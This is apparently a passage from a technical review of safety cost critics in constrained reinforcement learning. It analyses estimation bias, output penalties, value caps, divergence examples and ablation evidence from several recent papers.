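A newly initialised network usually gives outputs near zero. If costs are never negative, the critic therefore underestimates nearly all expected costs until it has learned from enough violations, and with a binary cost such examples are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once every 1,000 steps and the critic trains on random batches of 256 steps. About 77 per cent of the batches contain no violation. In those batches every target is 0.99 times one of the critic's own predictions, so they add no information about where the danger is.

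The problem gets worse as the policy improves. The navigation experiments in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) used a replay buffer of one million steps and episodes of 400 steps, so a full buffer holds 2,500 episodes. If one episode in ten ends in a failure, the buffer contains about 250 failures, but this eventually falls to two or three if training reduces the rate to one in 1,000. The critic's predictions near hazards then depend mostly on what it has learned from safe states, which tends to lower them. Gao and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Lipton and others, which found that agents periodically return to dangerous states after forgetting them.

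A binary cost also ignores distance, so a robot that passes a centimetre from a hazard receives the same cost of zero as one that passes a metre away. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) show that an ordinary critic underestimates the edges of hazards in Safety-Gymnasium's harder Goal task with the Car robot. They favour graded costs, such as the force of a collision or the distance to a hazard, because these give the critic information at more steps.

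Graded costs also have a drawback, because someone has to decide what counts as risky. Li and colleagues tried using time to collision and a similar risk measure as costs in simulated driving. The agent learned faster at first, but its final policy was worse than with a plain cost for collisions and other serious errors. They suggest that such measures cover only certain kinds of danger and so restrict what the agent explores.

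### A changing policy and old data

A cost critic predicts the discounted cost the agent will incur if it follows its current policy, so every policy update changes the correct prediction. Suppose a policy breaks a rule once every 40 steps, which makes the correct prediction about 2.5. If an update reduces this to once every 50 steps, the correct prediction falls to 2.0, and a critic that still predicts 2.5 everywhere is 0.5 too high.

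Bootstrapping slows the correction because each target contains 99 per cent of the same error. One full round of updates reduces the error only from 0.5 to 0.495, and halving it takes 69 rounds. A target network adds to the delay. According to *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation*, replay buffers and target networks help stability but do not solve every problem.

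Because of this lag, the critic overestimates cost while the policy becomes safer and underestimates it while the policy becomes more dangerous. If λ oscillates, the critic underestimates cost in the phases when violations are increasing. The lag is one of the few mechanisms here that produce overestimates, which Zhang and Guo designed their output penalty and value cap to prevent.

The replay buffer records the results of actions that earlier policies took, but a bootstrapped target uses the predicted cost of the action that the current policy would take in the next state. If the buffer contains nothing similar, the critic has to extrapolate, and the policy favours actions for which the extrapolated cost is low.

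Old data can also distort λ. Wu and colleagues' algorithm updates λ using the critic's average prediction over a batch from the buffer, which includes states that the current policy may rarely visit. Suppose half the batch comes from an earlier policy that stayed away from hazards, with an average prediction of 1.5, and half comes from the current policy, with an average of 3.0. The overall average is 2.25. If the budget is 2.5, λ falls even though the current policy is 20 per cent over budget. Data from an earlier policy that spent more time near hazards would bias λ upwards.

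### Comparing an estimate with a threshold

A uniform error in predicted reward does not change which action looks best, but a uniform error in predicted cost can move the multiplier λ the wrong way if the algorithm updates λ from the critic's estimate. With a true cost of 24, an estimate of 26 and a budget of 25, λ rises when it should fall. If the step size is 0.01 and both costs stay the same for 50 updates, λ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 when it should have fallen to 0.5.

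In practice the policy responds to the higher λ by reducing cost. The process settles when the estimate reaches 25, with the true cost at 23. If the estimate were always 2 too low, the process would settle at a true cost of 27. A constant error of 2 therefore has the same effect as changing the budget by 2.

Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that even a slight error can make λ completely wrong, because for a fixed policy the optimal λ is infinite if the estimated cost is over the budget and zero if it is not. This is correct for a fixed policy, but algorithms in practice change λ in small steps while the policy adapts, so a small constant error should do limited damage.

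Errors that grow with λ are more dangerous. When λ rises in response to violations, the policy shifts partly towards actions with lower true cost and partly towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The estimated cost can then fall to the budget while the true cost is still above it, so λ stops rising too early.

### Discounted estimates and undiscounted budgets

Comparing a discounted prediction with an undiscounted budget causes a much larger error. At γ = 0.99, a policy that spreads 25 violations evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of about 2.5. An algorithm that compared the discounted prediction directly with a budget of 25 would therefore let the agent commit about 250 violations per episode before λ began to rise.

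Li and colleagues therefore convert the budget into the critic's units with the formula

d_Q = d (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ))

where T is the number of steps in an episode and d_Q is the converted budget. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 2.5. In their navigation tasks, which have a budget of 10, 400 steps and γ = 0.975, it becomes 1.0. On-policy methods can avoid the conversion by using the measured cost of whole episodes.

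After conversion, smaller errors matter. The true cost of 24, the estimate of 26 and the budget of 25 become 2.4, 2.6 and 2.5, so an error of 0.2 is enough to move λ in the wrong direction, even though true values can reach 100. In the ten-action example, selection alone would produce a bias of that size if λ were large and the critic's errors had a standard deviation of 0.13, and bootstrapping could then enlarge the bias.

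The tolerance is smaller still when the budget is close to zero. In their driving experiments, Li and colleagues set a budget of 0.01 per episode and a cost of 10 for a collision, which allows one collision in 1,000 episodes. With 240 steps and γ = 0.975, the converted budget is about 0.0017. No critic's estimate is likely to be accurate enough to compare meaningfully with a budget that small. Li and colleagues chose the budget so that the vehicle would count as over budget throughout training and keep learning to reduce its cost.

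The formula also assumes that violations are evenly spaced. If all 25 occur in the first 25 steps, their discounted cost from the start of the episode is 22.2. If they all occur in the last 25 steps, it is about 0.001. An algorithm that uses only predictions at the start of an episode would treat these two policies very differently, although both exactly meet the budget.

Averaging the predictions over every step of the episode removes most of this problem. Late violations then give an average of 2.5, which matches the formula. Violations in the first 25 steps still give an average of only 0.3, because few steps come before them. An agent that commits most of its violations at the start of an episode could therefore exceed the budget several times over while its average prediction stayed below 2.5.

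### Measured errors

Researchers usually measure a critic's bias by running the policy many times and comparing the critic's predictions with the actual outcomes. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this for reward with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, on Atari games. DQN consistently predicted higher returns than its best policies earned, in some games by a very wide margin. In two games with extreme overestimates, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

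Wu and colleagues did a similar test for cost in 2024. They trained SAC-Lagrangian on two example tasks and, during training, ran the current policy for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted cost. The critic severely underestimated this average, and the agent often exceeded its budget. They plot the gap but do not give its size in the text. To correct the underestimate, they replaced the critic's estimate with a deliberately high one.

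The test shows that the bias existed but not that selection caused it, because the agent was also learning from old data while its policy changed. Wu and colleagues also gave competing off-policy methods 10 or 20 updates per environment step on one locomotion task and one button-pressing task. The extra updates increased reward but did not improve compliance with the budget, which suggests that the problem was not simply too little training.

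In 2025, Gao and colleagues found the same bias in two on-policy methods, Constrained Policy Optimization and the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. Across several environments, the critics' predictions were consistently lower than the true cost, which they estimated from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Old replayed data cannot explain the bias, since neither method uses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the bias to selection and correct for it with a memory of unsafe states. Slow learning from sparse costs could also explain it. Measuring the bias at different values of λ would help separate the two explanations, because selection bias should almost disappear when λ is near zero, while the effect of sparse costs should not.

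Gao and colleagues also conclude that underestimation causes the violations seen in training. For on-policy methods, a low average estimate is not enough to support this conclusion, because these methods can check the budget against measured episode costs and a uniform underestimate cancels out of the cost advantage. The underestimate has to be larger in some states than in others to mislead the policy. Gao and colleagues argue that the harm occurs in high-cost regions, where the critic rates dangerous states as safe and the agent enters them for the expected reward.

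Li and colleagues made the most recent of these measurements in 2026, on five Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with ten random seeds for each method. They compared the critics' predictions with the costs recorded in evaluation episodes. Early in training the critics underestimated cost, and the agents exceeded their budgets in both training and testing. Li and colleagues blame the sparse cost signal. Changing how the agent explored made little difference, so they consider underestimation the main obstacle on these tasks.

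Later in training, the estimates of Li and colleagues' method approached the true values, while those of the four competing off-policy methods were either too high or unstable. The high estimates show that a method designed to prevent underestimation can overestimate cost instead. None of the four shows how an uncorrected critic would behave, because each already included some device to make the agent more cautious about cost.

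## What theory says about shrinking and capping cost estimates

With the output penalty that Zhang and Guo chose, SMPO's critic minimises the following loss for each step in its data:

(Q − y)² + βQ²

Here Q is the prediction, y is the target c + γQ′, Q′ is the critic's prediction at the next state averaged over the policy's actions, and β is 0.1. Against a fixed target, a penalty of this size lowers the prediction by 9 per cent. In training, however, each new target is computed from predictions the penalty has already lowered, so the reductions compound.

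### How an output penalty shortens the horizon

The loss is smallest where its derivative, 2(Q − y) + 2βQ, equals zero, which gives Q = y/(1 + β). Writing out the target turns this into a recursion:

Q = (c + γQ′) / (1 + β)

An ordinary critic discounts a future cost by a factor of γ per step. The penalised critic discounts it by γ/(1 + β) per step, which for SMPO is 0.99/1.1 = 0.9, and then divides the result once more by 1.1. The critic's horizon, usually measured as 1/(1 − discount factor), falls from 100 steps to 10.

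| Costs to come | True discounted cost | Penalised prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 now | 1 | 0.909 |
| 1 in ten steps | 0.904 | 0.317 |
| 1 in 50 steps | 0.605 | 0.005 |
| 0.025 at every step | 2.5 | 0.227 |
| 1 at every step | 100 | 9.09 |

A steady cost of 0.025 per step uses up exactly the budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, but the penalised critic predicts only one eleventh of the true discounted cost. Even with β = 0.01, it would predict only half. To keep the underestimate below 10 per cent, β would have to be about 0.001.

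This calculation is not in Zhang and Guo's paper. It assumes that the critic can represent any function and that training continues until the predictions stop changing. The first assumption is unnecessary. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that training any differentiable critic with a lower discount factor produces exactly the same sequence of parameters as training it with the original discount factor plus an output penalty, if the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. The paper also proves this for the kind of target SMPO uses, which averages over the policy's next actions. In the notation used here, its formula for the equivalent penalty gives β = (0.99 − 0.9)/0.9 = 0.1.

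Their equivalence multiplies rewards by 1.1 to offset the division in the recursion. SMPO has no such correction, so with plain gradient steps and a target that stays fixed within each update, its penalised critic is an ordinary critic with a discount factor of 0.9, costs divided by 1.1 and a learning rate 1.1 times as high. How close it comes to the values in the table still depends on the network and the length of training.

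Lim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Regularized Q-learning*, derived an upper limit on the error this kind of penalty can cause. For a critic that can represent every function, with γ = 0.99, β = 0.1 and signals no larger than 1, the limit is 90.9. The error in the last row of the table equals this limit, since 100 − 9.09 = 90.9.

A uniform reduction in cost estimates would do little harm to a Lagrangian method, because λ would rise to compensate. But the penalty reduces estimates of distant costs far more than near ones, which can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose one action leads to a single violation in five steps, and another leads to ten consecutive violations starting in 40 steps. Their true discounted costs are 0.95 and 6.4, but the penalised predictions are 0.54 and 0.09. The critic therefore ranks the second action as safer, and no value of λ can correct that.

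SMPO's reward weight depends on the level of the critic's prediction, so shrinking that prediction can change the weight drastically. If an agent has already incurred a cost of 10 and is about to spend 20 steps inside a hazard zone, an accurate critic would predict 18.2, which brings the total to 28.2 and the weight to −33. The penalised critic predicts 8.0, which brings the total to 18.0 and the weight to 0.9995. SMPO then penalises the agent only after the violations have occurred, a delay the critic was supposed to prevent.

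The shorter horizon helps by limiting how far errors build up. If every target contains an error of the same size e, an ordinary critic's predictions can end up wrong by 100e, but a penalised critic's by only 9.1e. When a policy update makes predictions out of date, the resulting error also halves in seven rounds of updates instead of 69. A penalised critic should therefore give steadier estimates, although they are too low.

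Whether steadier estimates are worth the bias depends on the data. In random grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount factor made value estimates more accurate when data were scarce, even though the true values were defined with γ = 0.99. The benefit was greater when the data covered all states about evenly. Safety critics have few violations to learn from, which favours a penalty, but their data cover hazards and safe areas very unevenly, which weakens the case for one. In simulated robot tasks limited to 200,000 steps, discount factors of around 0.99 gave the best return, and with less data, lower ones generally did better. Those results are for reward, but they give no reason to expect a discount factor of 0.9 to suit SMPO's runs of 10 million steps.

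The penalty also lowers accurate predictions by the same proportion as ones that are too high. A designer who wants a ten-step horizon can get nearly the same effect by setting γ to 0.9, which makes the choice explicit.

### Weight decay and slope penalties

In a critic that simply stores one number for each state, the parameters are the predictions, so weight decay and an output penalty both penalise squared predictions. They still give different results. If a state makes up a share p of the training data and the coefficient of weight decay is η, the prediction for that state settles at

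Q = y × p/(p + η)

With weight decay of η = 0.001, the critic predicts 99 per cent of the target value for a state that makes up 10 per cent of the data, but only half for a state that makes up 0.1 per cent. With an output penalty of 0.1, it predicts 91 per cent for both. Amit and colleagues observe that an output penalty applies less to rarely visited states. This is true, but the prediction error also counts for less in those states, so the penalty shrinks predictions by the same proportion everywhere. A reasonably safe policy seldom visits dangerous states, so weight decay in this simple critic lowers predictions most where an underestimate is most harmful.

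In a neural network, states share parameters and the pattern is less clear. Amit and colleagues follow the common practice of exempting each layer's constant terms, called biases, from weight decay. The network can then predict a cost of 100 everywhere without any penalty, so this form of weight decay pulls the critic towards a constant that need not be zero. The penalty also depends on how the network represents a function. In a network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, multiplying one layer's parameters by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 changes the penalty but not the predictions.

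An input-gradient penalty is proportional to the squared slope of the predicted cost with respect to the action. For example, suppose the true cost is 5 + 4a, where the force a is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a straight line is fitted to it with each penalty separately, using a coefficient of 0.1. The output penalty gives 4.55 + 3.64a, which reduces both the level and the slope by 9 per cent. The input-gradient penalty gives 5 + 3.08a, which preserves the average level but reduces the slope by 23 per cent. For a straight line, weight decay that exempts the constant has the same result, because the slope is the only weight.

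Lagrangian SAC and DDPG follow the slope of the critic's cost estimate. For these methods, an input-gradient penalty can remove spurious bumps between data points, but it also weakens the real safety signal. SMPO depends mainly on the value of the estimate near the budget, which the output penalty lowers and the input-gradient penalty leaves roughly unchanged.

### When a penalty prevents divergence

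Convergence proofs offer another reason to regularise a critic. The combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, known as the deadly triad, can make predictions grow without limit. This can happen with only two states and one parameter, as in a standard example that Lim and colleagues take from a 1996 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

In a version for cost, state A always leads to state B, where the episode ends, and the critic predicts θ in A and 2θ in B. No cost occurs, so the correct value of θ is zero. For a sample from A, the target is 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ, which exceeds the prediction whenever θ is positive. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such update multiplies θ by 1 + 0.1 × (1.98 − 1) = 1.098. If θ starts at 1 and all samples come from A, it passes 100 within 50 updates.

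Samples from B correct the error because their target is zero. With small learning rates, θ shrinks on average if at least a fifth of the samples come from B. An on-policy agent visits A and B equally often, so its predictions do not diverge. They diverge only when the data contain far more visits to A than to B.

An output penalty of β changes the multiplier for samples from A to 1 + 0.1 × (0.98 − β). If all the data come from A, θ shrinks only when β exceeds 0.98. SMPO's value of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 1.088, so θ still diverges. Lim and colleagues used a penalty of 2, which gives 0.898 here, and their algorithm converged. But a penalty of 0.98 already cuts the effective discount factor to 0.5 and the horizon to two steps, so a penalty large enough to prevent divergence here also removes most of the critic's ability to predict long-term costs.

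Lim and colleagues also give a general condition that is sufficient for convergence. Take a sample from the data, let the policy act for one more step, and compare how often each state and action then occurs with how often the data contain it. If κ is the largest of these ratios, the condition is

β > γκ/2 − (2 − γ)/2

The proof is for Q-learning with linear critics under restrictive assumptions about the features, and there κ has to cover every deterministic policy. For a critic that evaluates a single policy, κ has to cover only that policy. With on-policy data, κ is 1 and the right-hand side is slightly negative, so no penalty is needed. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 is enough only up to κ = 1.22. SMPO empties its replay buffer at the start of every epoch, so its data come from a recent policy and κ should be close to 1. Protection against off-policy divergence is therefore a weak argument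 for SMPO's penalty.

The published version of this work, *Regularized Q-Learning* (Lim and Lee, 2024), also proves convergence with a regularisation term, but the term penalises the parameters instead of the predictions. Lim and Lee remark that penalising the predictions is known to solve a problem that has a modified discount factor.

Penalising parameters has its own dangers. In the two-state example, let leaving A cost 1 and let all the data come from A, where the output penalty and weight decay happen to coincide. The equilibrium is then

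θ = 1/(β − 0.98)

At β = 1 the critic predicts a cost of 50 in A, although the true cost is 1. At β = 2 it predicts 0.98. A penalty can therefore inflate a prediction far above the true cost before shrinking it. Lim and Lee describe this pattern in general terms as a "blowing up" phase followed by a "shrinking" phase.

Manek and Kolter, in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (2022), built more realistic examples with three states and a linear critic that could represent the true values almost perfectly. When 90 per cent of the data came from one state and 5 per cent from each of the other two, a parameter penalty near 0.0634 made the error arbitrarily large. With a different mix of data, no penalty strength did better than predicting zero everywhere. They also found sets of data distributions for which no single penalty worked well. This is a problem in reinforcement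 learning because the distribution changes with the policy.

They then trained 100 small neural networks on a nine-state problem. Regularisation made the results more alike across random starting points but increased the error, and for one data distribution the error rose at a penalty of about 0.001 before it fell. Lower variance between runs is therefore poor evidence that a critic has become more accurate. Manek and Kolter still consider regularisation reasonable if researchers test strengths across several orders of magnitude. Zhang and Guo report results only for β = 0.1 and β = 0.

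Penalising absolute rather than squared parameter values does not avoid the problem. *A Dantzig Selector Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2012) gives a two-state, off-policy example where one such method has no unique solution when the discount factor exceeds 5/6.

Whether a penalty is large enough also depends on how the algorithm updates the critic. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example with γ = 0.9 and a parameter penalty of 1. Small steps with a learning rate of 0.1 multiply the parameter by −0.1 each time, so it quickly reaches zero. Refitting the critic completely to each new set of targets multiplies the parameter by −2.7, so it diverges unless the penalty is raised above 6.02. An algorithm that trains for a long time between updates of its target network comes close to refitting, so it may need a stronger penalty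 than one that takes small steps.

In other cases a target network helps more than a penalty. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) tested both on Baird's counterexample, a problem on which standard off-policy methods diverge. The paper's algorithms with a target network converged even without a penalty, while a mild penalty alone did not make the standard algorithms converge. The paper's theory does require a penalty, and Manek and Kolter calculated that its error bound is loose on their own three-state problem, at about 2,000 times the error of predicting zero.

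Layer normalisation is a newer remedy that does not change the discount factor. It rescales the activations inside a layer of the network to a standard mean and spread. The rescaled activations have the same overall size for every input, so the size of the last layer's weights limits the prediction, even for unfamiliar actions. In the two-state example, if B's feature is rescaled from 2 to 1, each sample from A multiplies θ by 0.999 instead of 1.098, so θ shrinks without any penalty. With only one feature, the critic would then give A and B the same estimate, but a real network has many features.

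Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, prove that layer normalisation combined with a squared penalty can make training converge with off-policy data and no target network. They distinguish instability caused by off-policy data, which disappears when the data are on-policy, from instability caused by the curvature of a neural network, which can remain. SMPO's nearly on-policy data therefore do not guarantee a stable critic. Their algorithm converged on Baird's counterexample, where versions without regularisation failed, and competed well with established methods on games. These tests concern reward, and Gallici and colleagues note that a critic can converge to inaccurate values.

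Some regularised methods converge to the true values. *A Non-asymptotic Analysis of Non-parametric Temporal-Difference Learning* (2022) proves this for averaged estimates from a very flexible class of functions. An output penalty would have to fade during training to achieve the same result, because a fixed penalty leaves a bias however much data the agent collects.

### Value caps

A value cap can be free of bias because it changes only predictions outside its range. If the range contains the true value, clipping never increases the error. With a true cost of 30 and a range of 0 to 100, clipping a prediction of 140 to 100 reduces its error from 110 to 70, and clipping −5 to 0 reduces the error from 35 to 30. Clipping also never moves two predictions further apart, so when a critic bootstraps from clipped predictions, its largest error after each full round is still at most γ times what it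 was before.

The safe range is therefore 0 to 100 for a cost critic with γ = 0.99, and 0 to 1 for a failure critic. These ranges rule out impossible values but not an ordinary overestimate, such as a prediction of 20 when the true cost is 2.5.

A cap below some true values causes underestimates. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) analyses a smooth version of clipping, although its regularisation applies to the policy and not to the critic. Each step of bootstrapping adds an error of at most γ times the largest amount that the truncation removes from a true value. Over many steps, these errors can accumulate to 1/(1 − γ) times that amount, which is 100 times when γ = 0.99.

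Where the algorithm applies the cap determines whether the error spreads. An agent that will enter a hazard zone in 50 steps and never leave has a true discounted cost of 60.5. If the algorithm limits every training target to 25, the predicted cost is 25 inside the zone and 15.1 when the agent is 50 steps from entering. The earlier prediction is well under the cap, but it is only about a quarter of the true cost.

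SMPO avoids this because it clips only the value that enters the reward weight. The critic's targets use unclipped predictions, so an error caused by the cap affects only the weight at that step.

SMPO's range of 0 to 25 does exclude some true values. An accurate prediction reaches the cap when the next 29 steps will all be unsafe, because

(1 − 0.99^29) / (1 − 0.99) = 25.3

Violations spread evenly at the budgeted rate add up to only 2.5, so the cap affects only long, unbroken stretches of unsafe behaviour. An agent facing such a stretch will exceed its budget anyway, and the weight already falls to zero at the cap. The capped estimate still shows that the agent will exceed its budget, but understates by how much.

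The cap has even less effect when combined with the output penalty. With β = 0.1, the penalised recursion allows predictions of at most 9.09, for an agent that breaks a rule at every step. A critic that has converged to these values never reaches the cap of 25. The cap can then act only on errors, for example early in training or on unfamiliar actions, where it adds no bias.

The cap is useful against such errors because SMPO's weight is so steep. At the start of an episode, when no cost has been incurred, even a prediction that is far too high can lower the weight only to zero. Zhang and Guo also give numerical overflow as a reason for the cap, but the cap does not fully prevent overflow because the cost already incurred is not capped. At a measured cost of 81, with the prediction at its limit, the weight contains 3^81, or about 4 × 10^38, which is more than a standard 32-bit floating-point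 number can hold.

### Where a clip removes the gradient

A clip's output is constant beyond either end of its range, so its derivative there is zero. The effect on learning again depends on where the clip is applied.

If the loss compares the clipped prediction with the target, a prediction outside the range can get stuck. For example, suppose the range is 0 to 25, the raw output is 40 and the target is 3. The loss is (25 − 3)² = 484, and a slightly lower raw output would give the same loss, so the gradient is zero and the example doesn't correct the error. Clipping the target instead avoids this, because the loss then uses the raw output of 40 and training pulls it down towards 3.

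SMPO's critic has a one-sided version of the first problem at zero. Its output layer is a ReLU, which prevents negative predictions but has no gradient when its input is negative. If an update overshoots and pushes this input below zero for a dangerous action, the critic predicts zero cost, and observing a violation there does not raise the prediction. Only updates from other examples can bring the input back above zero. Long runs of safe data and an output penalty both keep predictions close to zero, where such an overshoot is more likely. A smooth alternative such as softplus, log(1 + e^x), also prevents negative predictions, and its gradient is never exactly zero.

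Clipping the critic's output before it reaches the policy does not affect the critic's training, but it can remove the policy's safety signal. In a method that differentiates the critic, all actions with predicted costs above the cap are treated as equally bad, so the policy gets no information about which change would make it safer. SMPO is less affected. The first part of its gradient uses the weight itself, which remains low at the cap. The second part uses the slope of the weight, and Zhang and Guo's formula for that slope omits the derivative of the clip. An implementation that follows the formula therefore keeps this part at the cap, while automatic differentiation through the clip would set it to zero.

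Change clipping temporarily removes the gradient. If a prediction may move by at most 0.2 per round, a critic that starts at zero needs at least 13 rounds to reach 2.5, however large the observed costs are. The limit does not change the value the critic eventually reaches for a fixed policy, but it makes the critic underestimate costs for longer while the policy is becoming more dangerous.

Gradient-norm clipping never sets a gradient to zero, but it can bias a critic when costs are rare. For example, a critic might learn the average of a cost that is 1 in 1% of samples and 0 otherwise, using one sample per update and clipping the error at 0.1. Clipping shrinks the upward pull of a violation from almost 1 to 0.1 but leaves the small downward pulls of safe samples unchanged. The two balance where 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.99 × Q, so the critic predicts about 0.001 instead of 0.01. Larger batches weaken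 this effect because averaging over many samples makes extreme gradients less common. With a batch of 256, the average error would rarely come near the limit, and the bias would almost vanish.

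## Experiments that remove a regulariser or a clip

The calculations above suggest that SMPO's output penalty makes its critic's estimates steadier but far too low. Training the same agent without the penalty would test this, as Zhang and Guo did on two navigation tasks. Few such tests exist for cost critics, so most evidence on regularisers and clips comes from algorithms that optimise only reward.

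### SMPO without its penalty

Zhang and Guo tested versions of SMPO on Safety Gym's Goal task with the Point robot, at level 1 (PointGoal1) and level 2 (PointGoal2), which has more hazards. One version set β to 0 instead of 0.1. Another left out the gradient through the critic, the right-hand sum in SMPO's policy gradient. A third kept the budget at 25 throughout instead of lowering it from 50 over the first 50 epochs. They trained each version three times for 10 million steps.

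| Part removed | PointGoal1 | PointGoal2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output penalty | Lower reward for much of training, similar at the end; cost converges more slowly and varies more | Lower reward for much of training, similar at the end; reward and cost both vary much more |
| Gradient through the critic | Reward rises much more slowly and varies more | Reward rises much more slowly and varies more |
| Loosened early budget | Much lower reward early in training | Much lower reward, with more variation |

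Reward ended up about the same with and without the penalty, so the penalty seems to make learning faster and more consistent rather than improve the final policy. Zhang and Guo conclude that regularisation stabilises the critic.

The evidence for this is thin. The paper shows curves but no table of final values, and three runs give very little information about variability. If results are normally distributed, a standard test at the 5 per cent level can detect a difference in spread between two groups of three runs only when one group's standard deviation is more than six times the other's. The 333 epochs in the curves don't make up for the small number of runs, because epochs from the same run are not independent.

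Zhang and Guo also infer a steadier critic from steadier rewards and costs, without measuring the critic's error. Other parts of an algorithm can also make rewards and costs steadier. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), changing only the optimiser of the reward critics altered how much the cost varied. When Liu and colleagues removed a term that keeps their corrected actions close to the policy's own, most measures of both reward and cost got worse. Neither experiment changed how the cost critic was trained.

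Zhang and Guo kept the value cap in every version of the experiment. A converged critic trained with the penalty never reaches the cap, but when the penalty is removed, the cap still keeps the largest overestimates from reaching the reward weight. The experiment may therefore understate how much the penalty would matter without the cap. To test this, they would have needed to remove the cap from versions with and without the penalty.

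One reason given for loosening the early budget is that an untrained critic may penalise rewards too heavily. The costs already incurred could explain the result just as well, because the magnitude of SMPO's weight also grows exponentially with them. If an episode's cost reaches 60, the weight is about −59,000 with a budget of 50, but about −5 × 10^16 with a budget of 25. A perfect critic would not help an agent learn from weights this extreme.

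### Steadier learning or lower predictions

The penalty may help because it makes the critic learn more steadily or because it makes the critic predict lower costs. Either effect would explain the higher reward during training.

Suppose a policy breaks a rule every 20 steps, twice the rate the budget allows. The true discounted cost is 5, but a converged critic trained with the penalty predicts 0.45. When the measured cost reaches 20, an accurate critic's prediction brings the total to 25, and the reward weight falls to zero. The penalised critic's prediction brings the total to only 20.45, which gives a weight of 0.993, and the weight stays positive for about another 90 steps. With the penalty, the agent is therefore trained to pursue the task for longer in each episode, even if the critic is no more accurate than it would be without it.

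If lower predictions were the whole explanation, the agent should also break more rules, because the penalty on its reward arrives later. Zhang and Guo don't report more rule-breaking, and in PointGoal1 the cost converged sooner with the penalty. This is some evidence for steadier learning.

However, lower predictions can themselves make learning steadier, because they keep the total out of the range where the weight changes steeply. In the same example, an error of 2 in either direction would move the ordinary critic's weight between 0.89 and −8. If a constant error in the training targets caused this, the penalised critic's error would be one eleventh as large, and its weight would stay at about 0.99.

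With fairly little extra work, Zhang and Guo could train the critic without a penalty and divide its output by 11 before using it in the reward weight. This would lower the predictions without changing how the critic learns. If the agent then did as well as full SMPO, lower predictions would be enough to explain the benefit.

Testing more values of β would also help, since a single value can mislead. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several strengths of a penalty on disagreement between two reward critics. They trained robots while an adversary disturbed them, with five runs per setting, then measured the average return under changed physical conditions such as mass and friction.

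| Penalty coefficient | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 213.6 | 93.0 | 232.9 | 295.1 |
| 0.00001 | 238.5 | 67.0 | 231.9 | 293.5 |
| 0.0001 | 263.5 | 131.8 | 240.8 | 301.5 |
| 0.001 | 205.2 | 88.1 | 220.6 | 285.5 |
| 0.01 | 216.2 | 122.0 | 240.2 | 298.0 |

On every task, scores were higher with a penalty of 0.0001 than with 0, but lower with 0.001, so an experiment that tested only one nonzero value could find that the penalty helps or that it hurts, depending on the value. Much of the difference is probably noise. On Walker-Run, the largest gain is 50 points, but the standard deviation between runs is also nearly 50.

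### How far ahead a safety critic should look

SMPO's penalty cuts the critic's horizon from 100 steps to 10, so experiments that vary the horizon directly are also relevant. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a failure critic for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The critic predicts whether the robot will go the next H steps without a failure that ends the episode, such as a fall. If predicted safety drops too far, a formula shifts the action in the direction that raises predicted safety fastest.

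Ju and colleagues add an input-gradient penalty, weighted at 0.0001, and weight decay, weighted at 0.00001, to the critic's training loss. They say that the gradient penalty stabilises the critic and makes it less sensitive to small disturbances. But they report no experiment in the main text or the appendix that removes either term, so their results do not show whether these regularisers help.

The effect is hard to predict from the formula. Apart from a small allowance for uncertainty, the correction equals the shortfall in predicted safety divided by the critic's slope. Halving the slope would double the correction if the shortfall stayed the same, but a flatter critic may also produce smaller shortfalls.

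Ju and colleagues did vary the horizon. They trained on flat ground with horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, with five runs each, then tested the robots on flat and uneven ground with random errors in the actions or sudden pushes. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best or nearly the best success rate in most conditions. With one step the robot reacted too late, and with 50 it became too cautious, which reduced its return and sometimes its success rate. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, which this ablation did not include.

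Ju and colleagues attribute the poor results at a 50-step horizon to harder training and overfitting. But even a perfect critic could have become more cautious. If the robot has a 1.5 per cent chance of falling at each step, its chance of staying up is 69 per cent over 25 steps but 47 per cent over 50. With a safety threshold of 60 per cent, the same situation counts as safe over 25 steps but unsafe over 50. A fair comparison would adjust the threshold for each horizon.

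The way training data is sampled also makes the critic more cautious. Ju and colleagues draw 80 per cent of each batch from a store of unsafe examples so that the critic does not forget rare failures. If 5 per cent of the states the robot visits are unsafe, a critic trained this way would predict a risk of about 43 per cent when the true risk is 1 per cent, before other adjustments. This sampling may matter much more than the two small regularisers.

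Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier predictor of falls in humanoid robots. Their critic detected failures about 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground, compared with 12 and 17 for SafeFall. The two methods differ in their labels, training loss and number of networks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the regularisers either. The error rates reported for flat ground are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. The critic misclassified 8 per cent of unsafe episodes and 7 per cent of safe ones, which implies an accuracy of at least 92 per cent, but Ju and colleagues report 62 per cent.

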